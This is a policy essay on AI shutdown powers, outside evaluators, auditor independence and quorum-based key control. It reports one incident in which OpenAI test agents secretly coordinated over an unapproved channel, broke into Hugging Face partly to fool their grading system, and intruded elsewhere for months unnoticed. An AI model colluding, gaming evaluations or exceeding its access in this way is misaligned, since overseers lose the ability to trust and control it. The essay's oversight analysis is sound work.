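Most of these require no harm, so the secretary could step in early if a system deceived its monitors. But the incident must already have happened, so good evidence that criminals could use a model to attack a power grid next week would not be enough. The faulty discharge letters would probably not qualify either until ten patients had died, because a model that leaves out allergies is not pursuing a goal of its own.

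The loss-of-control scenario could also encourage wrongful use. AI systems often do things nobody intended, and an official who wanted to stop a model could describe many of them as unintended goals. The bill mainly protects against this by requiring any action the secretary orders to be proportionate to the incident.

### Incidents that begin in a test

All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or "other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because developers would have an incentive to run fewer tests if a bad result could lead to a shutdown order.

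OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not released the model involved, so the bill may not cover the incident. This may be because the bill was written before the break-in was public. Its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

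A lawyer for the government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion once a system enters a computer its testers had no permission to use.

### After the secretary gives an order

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied.

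The department would have to verify this itself, through an audit, system data, an inspection or other forensic work. This requirement is one of the bill's best features. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had no comparable check.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. That court would be the first independent check, and the bill sets no deadline for its ruling. Hospitals that lost their software could use neither procedure, because the bill offers them only to the company.

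The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restoring service, so a company could repair the fault and still have to wait for the secretary to lift the order.

### Whether a $20 million fine is enough

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The maximum fine would have been less than 16% of that daily revenue, and about 11% by the third quarter, when revenue had reached about $184 million a day.

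If the fine were the only consequence, a company might do better to keep running any model that earned it more than $20 million a day after costs. The chance of detection *p* would be close to 1 because the department checks compliance, but the penalty *L* would still be smaller than the gain *g*.

The bill also lets the department refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A judge could order the company to stop the model. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt, raise the fines until it complied and jail the people responsible. Contempt is a much stronger threat than the bill's own fine, but it takes longer. The department has to offer a hearing before it imposes a fine, so neither penalty would stop a model in the first hour if its developer refused.

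### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the same day. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls a risk catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The secretary could act before such an incident occurred.

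The bill also covers development and internal use, so a secretary who knew of the danger could have stopped a test like OpenAI's. Emergency orders have no revenue threshold and could apply to any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not evade it by releasing a slightly changed copy. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

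The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding.

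Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once they were met. Under this rule, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to fix.

The provisional order is the weakest point. The secretary may choose the officer who runs the hearing, and no court could suspend the order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could last more than twice as long as the June shutdown before a judge saw it. If the secretary let it lapse after 45 days, a judge might never review it. The secretary could not issue another on the same facts, but 45 days without its main product could ruin a small developer.

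The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. This would help prevent a repeat of June, but a government could still avoid the procedure by relying on export law, as the June letter did, and saying it was worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe.

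Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill. But anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison may deter an executive who is willing to risk the company's money.

### Other proposals for a stop

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any company selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build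 a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks.

Paul has a point about broad definitions. The larger problem is that Kennedy's bill deals only with the ability to stop a model. OpenAI and Anthropic can already stop the models they host, but people worry that they may not want to.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to take reasonable care. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, reports that negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, with federal courts involved. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought the senators' bill was the only one of its kind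 with a chance of passing before 2027. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $47 billion, 3% would be about $1.4 billion, equal to about 70 days of the maximum fine in Lieu's bill. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers models on the European market, so it would not apply to a test inside an American laboratory.

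California has not yet decided whether to require a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether one is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He also asked for advice on having independent organisations continually verify that the switch works, and on counting events like the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). California would have more influence than most states because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The United Kingdom rejected an amendment that would have created a shutdown power.

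The table compares these measures as they stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Condition | Time limit on a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce secretary | National security, with no details given | None | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | None | In a House committee |
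| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Failed to get fast-track approval |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | None | In force |
| California order | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Feasibility report due on 16 November |

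The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. House Democrats, who will control the House from January, have elected him to lead their caucus, so he will be well placed to try again. On 19 November Trahan proposed a version of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws, which the original would override, but a week later she had not published the text.

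### Authority that no company has

A government has a better claim than a company to decide which risks the public should bear. Voters can remove a president whose cabinet shuts down too many or too few models, but not Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors. The Pentagon made a similar argument when it refused to let a supplier limit lawful military work.

A government can also force a developer to comply. In September Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, but none of them can stop the others' models. A government can require every developer in its territory to stop under the same conditions. Neither House bill goes that far, since each order would apply to a named company, but both would hold rivals to the same conditions.

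A court can make a minister give reasons for a decision, while a developer or a trust can act without explaining itself to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would also require the secretary to publish final orders and to notify Congress of every emergency order within three days.

Courts are much better at correcting the wrongful use of a power than a failure to use it. Both House bills say that the secretary "may" give an order, but neither gives patients a way to demand one or sets a fine for a secretary who ignores a warning.

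A government with the power to order a shutdown could realistically fail to use it, because governments also gain from leaving models on. They want the tax revenue and the military advantage, and they worry about falling behind other countries. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. A member of his cabinet would need courage to shut down a leading American model the following week. Congress could make warnings harder to ignore by requiring the secretary to answer serious ones in writing within a few days and send the answer to a congressional committee.

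### Political misuse

Both House bills give the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. In the terms used earlier, the secretary is an agent of the president, not a trustee for the public. A president could press the secretary to stop a model because its developer had criticised him or because a rival had donated to his campaign. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding and did not accuse anyone of acting for such reasons. A federal judge has since found that other officials punished the company for its speech, though an appeals court disagreed.

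The FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates would make a dishonest shutdown order harder to defend, but the order could still do its damage in the first 45 days. A better safeguard would be to treat a shutdown order somewhat like a search warrant, with a judge on call to approve it within hours. In a real emergency, the secretary could act first and seek approval within 48 hours. Judges know little about AI, but they can notice when an official has no evidence or has asked for far more than the evidence supports.

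Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the AI Kill Switch Act would do more harm than good. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the power to order a shutdown is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack in time. He is probably right that an order would come too late, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident and AI agents can break into a network in far less time. The power would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, or a developer that refuses to stop.

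He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and then stop competing to do better. A long list of required tests could have this effect. The objection is less convincing against requiring a working off switch, since companies with one can still compete on how rarely they need to use it.

### Officials who have to rely on others

The June order also showed how hard it is for officials to judge technical evidence. They had a report from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also competes with Anthropic. If they had asked CAISI to run the same requests through other public models before issuing the order, they might have learned in a day or two that the bypass gave users little they couldn't already get from those models.

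The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this. If the commerce secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order would have to include a technical assessment that applies them. The secretary would also have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, and licensed assessors working with the largest developers would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the secretary could overrule the under secretary, and a provisional order would need no technical assessment. Overruling the under secretary is sometimes right, since the secretary also has to think about hospitals and power grids. Such a decision would be easier to trust if the secretary had to publish the under secretary's advice with the order.

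### The limits of territory

A government can reliably give orders only to companies within its reach. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. The Commerce Department could cut off attackers' access to Fable but not to Kimi. A national shutdown works best when the model is far ahead of anything available elsewhere.

People outside the country that orders a shutdown have the reverse problem. If Canada or Britain passed its own shutdown law, its government could stop a model but could not keep one running after Washington had ordered it off. Britain would lack that power even though its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. To keep using AI after such an order, hospitals in either country would need another supplier or an installed copy received beforehand.

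## Outside evaluators and auditors

In June, US officials ordered Anthropic's models offline because of a report from a competitor, Amazon. Officials, boards and customers would get better evidence from an *outside evaluator*, a separate body that examines a developer's models and safety practices. An *auditor* does similar work, usually by checking a company against a written standard.

An evaluator raises *p*, the chance of detection in the inequality. The developer in the earlier example gained $100 million by ignoring a fault and risked losing $350 million if caught, but *p* was only 0.08 when discovery depended on visible harm. If an evaluator inside the company would find and report such a fault half the time, *p* would be at least 0.5 and the expected loss at least $175 million, so the developer would do better to keep its promise. The evaluator doesn't provide this deterrent if it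 may tell only the managers who ignored the fault.

### Four levels of power

Suppose a developer has tested the update that leaves allergies out of the hospitals' discharge letters, and some of its engineers have noticed the problem. An evaluator could have any of four powers:

- **To look:** it can read the test results and question the engineers.
- **To publish:** it can tell the hospitals and the public what it found, without the developer's approval.
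- **To certify:** it can grant or refuse an approval that the developer wants, for example to sell to hospitals or to defend itself in court.
- **To stop:** it can halt the release itself.

An evaluator whose only power is to inspect is useful when managers have missed a fault and would fix it if they knew, but it does little when they know of the fault and have decided not to fix it. The other powers also depend on how much the evaluator can see, so a certificate means little if the evaluator read only documents the developer chose.

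### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Earlier outside reviews of Anthropic mostly began with a document the company had written. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, published its review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). Anthropic let METR read the report without redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report and notes that the company relied substantially on evidence it had not made public. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

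On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

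The promise did not specify what the evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, says both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, including private interviews with staff and openness about what a developer had withheld.

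Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had started work with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when a risk question depends on it. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

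Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was redacted.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish, even when a finding would embarrass the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is currently in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

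In each case, Anthropic chose the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they assess. METR meets that condition, takes no payment, and relies on donations. The consulting firm Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is probably too large to depend on evaluation fees, but it could lose a valuable partner by publishing a harsh evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that a developer's embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with it.

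Six people can also see little of a company with 5,300 employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them there than not, and suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable. That seems right, and in the meantime the six could check a few important promises thoroughly, for example by verifying whether a training run the company says it has paused has really stopped.

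### What a reader can check after redactions

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based one of the reports on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data. The work began before the embedded team arrived and was separate from it, but it gives some idea of how useful the right to publish is.

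The finding was awkward for the company because its chief executive had called for slower progress about a month into those 11 weeks. But investors may have seen it as good news, so this case doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that could stop a share sale.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

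The argument is fair, but it leaves readers taking METR's word for the conclusion instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR gains much less from a reassuring answer. A second evaluator with the same access could help further by reading the unredacted version and saying whether it supports what METR published.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site.

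The outside investigators could read the agents' messages to one another and the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unapproved message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face over several days. They broke in partly to learn how to fool the system grading their test. Hugging Face's records could show the intrusion but not the reasons for it, so outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn those reasons.

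The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited the researchers to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been breaking into other systems unnoticed for two months before that. OpenAI's own technical report covers the whole period, but in less depth than METR's, so the public has only the company's account of most of those two months.

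There were also too many records for three people to read in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the three, said the main problem was that the AI analysis was credulous and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change with later models.

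An evaluator could use another developer's model to read the records, but that would give OpenAI's confidential files to a competitor. The evaluator could avoid this by running a public model on its own machines, though the results would be somewhat worse. Either way, people should read a random sample of the records and compare their findings with the model's.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR asked for more than a reconstruction of events. METR argues that investigators should be able to run the models involved and study their training data to learn what in the training led to the behaviour. Without that access, a developer may close the route the agents used but keep training new agents to behave the same way. METR says it had already documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents deliberately acted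 against their users' intentions.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, and an internal team checks the monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

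The accord lets the auditor inspect a company but doesn't promise that anyone outside the company will read the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

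The best part of the accord may be that it lets the auditor report directly to the board. Directors and trustees otherwise depend on managers for most of what they know. At OpenAI, for instance, the auditor's report could go to Zico Kolter's committee, which can halt a release, so someone could act on the report even if the public never saw it. A careful director would insist on receiving it before managers had a chance to edit it.

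### What legislators would add

A company that uses an outside evaluator voluntarily can drop it after an unfavorable report. Illinois SB 315, which provides for annual audits, would make that harder. It is one of several transparency bills that Anthropic has backed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A year is a long time between audits of AI models. METR found that Anthropic had made about as much progress on standard tests in the past year as in the previous two years combined, so a January audit may describe a very different model from the one on sale in December. If a February update introduced the allergy fault, patients could be at risk for eleven months before the next audit. Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether safety staff can reach the board or whether anyone has rehearsed a shutdown.

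California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence if someone sued it for injury or property damage. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek an examination voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would need their business. A patient harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had been careless. The main protection would be the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's approval, but that would probably happen after the harm.

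Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. The register would give no one new power over a model, but careless auditors would risk damaging their reputations.

The FRONTIER Act would go further and license independent assessors for the largest developers. Developers have little reason to complain about a lenient assessor, but the government could revoke the licence of one who approved everything. Assessors would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model. This process is too slow for an attack already under way, but faster than waiting for a published report.

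None of the schemes in the table gives the evaluator itself the power to stop a model.

| Scheme | What the outsider can do | Power |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Investigate one week of events and report on them | To look and publish |
| METR inside Anthropic | Work with employee-like access and publish after narrow redactions | To look and publish |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | To look, and to publish with approval |
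| White House Accord | Assess a company's controls and report to its board | To look |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit a developer every year | To look, at least |
| California SB 813 | Grant a certificate that helps in court | To certify |
| California AB 1405 | Join a public register of auditors | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act | Assess a developer and report imminent danger | To look and warn |

Anthropic has since asked for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five elements a federal law should contain. In an earlier essay, he proposed that qualified outsiders test models and that a government agency block any model that poses an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. The evaluators would supply the evidence, and officials accountable to voters would decide whether to block a model.

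### Auditors in Gujarat

Most outside evaluators work for an AI developer that chose them. It is hard to measure how much this distorts their reports, because nobody knows the true level of risk to compare them with. Pollution is easier to measure, and the best evidence of this kind of distortion comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half under the existing system. For the rest, they changed several rules at once:

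- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- A separate team went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The independent team found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would pass.

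Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard. The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary from plant to plant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

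Because the experiment tested the changes as a package, it does not show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements, or whether a better fee alone would have been enough.

### From chimneys to AI models

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor probably applies to AI evaluators too. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, even if nobody fabricates results. METR removes part of that reason by refusing payment. But its research depends on the access and free model use that developers give it, and a developer could withdraw both.

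Random assignment is much harder to copy because very few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to draw lots. If there were only four such organisations, and one worked for a rival, a second had a joint business with the developer and a third had no staff free, only one would be left to choose from.

Evaluators also need more help from the company than Gujarat's auditors did. An auditor can put a probe in a chimney with little help from the plant, but someone studying how a model behaves needs records, computing power and engineers willing to explain what they did. A developer could give a randomly assigned evaluator only what the rules required, and might tell more to one it had picked and trusted. A law that imposed random assignment would therefore also need to specify what the evaluator must be able to see, and penalise obstruction.

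Repeat checks work when there is a right answer. A second team can confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported, that a filter blocks the requests it should block, or that a training run stopped on the stated date. But it cannot directly measure how dangerous a new model is, and disagreement between two careful teams on that question may not mean that either did a bad job. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be difficult, because the truth might take years to emerge, if it ever did.

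The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could order them to close. A truthful report about an AI model, even from evaluators with excellent access, may not change anything if the only people who read it wanted the model released.

### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could pay into a common fund for evaluators, in proportion to their revenue. Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Finding fifty qualified people would be harder than paying them, especially as the developers want to hire them too. If a government ran the fund, it could cut funding for an evaluator whose findings it disliked. A board with members from several groups, including hospitals and other large users, would be harder for any one group to control.

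The same board could choose the evaluator from a list, while allowing the developer to object to a candidate who works for a competitor. It could appoint the evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer could end the arrangement only for serious misconduct. The evaluator would have time to learn how the company works and would have less to fear from a critical report. But the evaluator might also grow too friendly with the company's staff, which is a common route to capture, so a different evaluator should take over when the term ends.

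Banning evaluators from doing other business with the developer would deal with cases like Accenture's, but it would also exclude some of the few firms large enough to send a big team. A reasonable compromise would be to let such firms do technical work, such as testing filters, but leave published judgements about risk to evaluators without commercial ties.

Giving more evaluators deeper access would create more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Attackers who find a developer's defences too strong may well try its evaluator's instead. Evaluators can work only on the developer's computers, as METR does inside Anthropic. This lowers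 the risk but gives the company more opportunity to watch what they look at.

Someone other than the developer needs to settle disputes over redactions. METR can complain publicly that Anthropic has removed too much, but readers can't tell who is right. A retired judge with a technical adviser could read the disputed passage privately and rule within a week. The developer would keep its real trade secrets but would have to justify any other redaction.

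It would be safer to let evaluators demand a written answer from the board within, say, two days, and send their warning to the regulator if the answer was unconvincing, than to let them stop a model themselves. Evaluators may be the first outsiders to understand a danger, and waiting for a board or a minister could waste days. But nobody elected them, and six people who misread a set of records could take software away from every hospital that relied on it. Developers would also have a strong reason to show them less. If evaluators could only demand an answer, the directors could still make the wrong decision, but there would be a record that they had been warned.

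## Splitting a control among several key holders

A developer, a board and a minister may each have reasons to ignore a warning or misuse the power to stop a model. One answer is to give none of them sole control. Under a *quorum* rule, written k-of-n, at least k of n holders must agree before the control works. For example, a developer might need approval from three of five people before putting a withdrawn model back on sale, with hospitals, a regulator and researchers choosing most of the five.

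A contract can require the key holders' approval, but whoever runs the servers can break it. Cryptography makes the requirement harder to break, because a computer can check for the approval and stop if it is missing.

### Dividing a secret

Physical locks are a clumsy way to enforce a quorum. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir proposed a method that uses simple algebra instead.

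Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. So f(1) = 10 stays 10, f(2) = 13 becomes 2, and f(3) = 16 becomes 5. The three holders receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

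Two points are enough to find a line. Between the first two shares, the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from (1, 10) gives f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of holders get the same answer.

A single holder with only the point (1, 10) learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can lead to any secret from 0 to 10, and all eleven are equally likely. For a quorum of three, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Real schemes use a prime number far larger than 11, so that nobody can guess the secret.

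The holders can replace their shares without changing the secret by drawing a new line through the same starting value. A thief who steals one share this year and another after the change cannot combine them. Shamir also shows that one person can hold several shares, so a company president could sign alone while other executives would need colleagues to sign with them. Judging a quorum therefore requires knowing how many shares each holder has.

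### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's main example, a company signs its cheques digitally, and any three executives can approve one. They insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The whole key exists briefly inside the device. If someone has tampered with the device, it can keep a copy of the key, and whoever holds that copy can sign cheques alone.

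A *threshold signature* avoids this. Each holder uses their own share to calculate part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. The numbers above roughly show how it works. Doubling the first holder's value and subtracting the second's gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret. Suppose that signing the message "4" meant multiplying it by the secret, which gives 28, or 6 modulo 11. The first holder sends 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11. The second sends −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. Adding the two parts gives the correct signature, 6, without anyone having seen the secret.

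Multiplication would be useless in practice, because anyone could divide by 4 to find the secret. Real schemes use calculations that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. The holders can also create their shares together, so no one ever knows the whole key.

Key holders keep more control over an AI model when they jointly sign orders than when they share a secret that decrypts its weights. They lose control the first time they rebuild the secret, because whoever owns the machine can then copy the weights. A signature can approve a single order, such as running one named model until 1 March, and the next order needs a new quorum.

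### How many should have to agree

Suppose there are five independent holders, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning that they would sign an order they should refuse. Under a 3-of-5 rule, wrongful use requires at least three corrupt holders. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five, and 5 the number of ways to choose four.

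Suppose, separately, that each holder has a 10% chance of being absent when the others need them. The rule then fails if at least three are absent, and the probability of that is also about 0.0086. A single holder would fail in each of these ways 10% of the time. The table gives the figures for every possible quorum.

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can use the control | Chance that too few holders are present |
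|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures makes wrongful use almost impossible, but the control then fails about two times in five because somebody is missing.

A corrupt holder can also refuse to sign a justified order, perhaps because the developer has promised them a job. If each holder had a 10% chance of refusing on top of the 10% chance of being absent, a justified order would fail under a 3-of-5 rule about 5% of the time.

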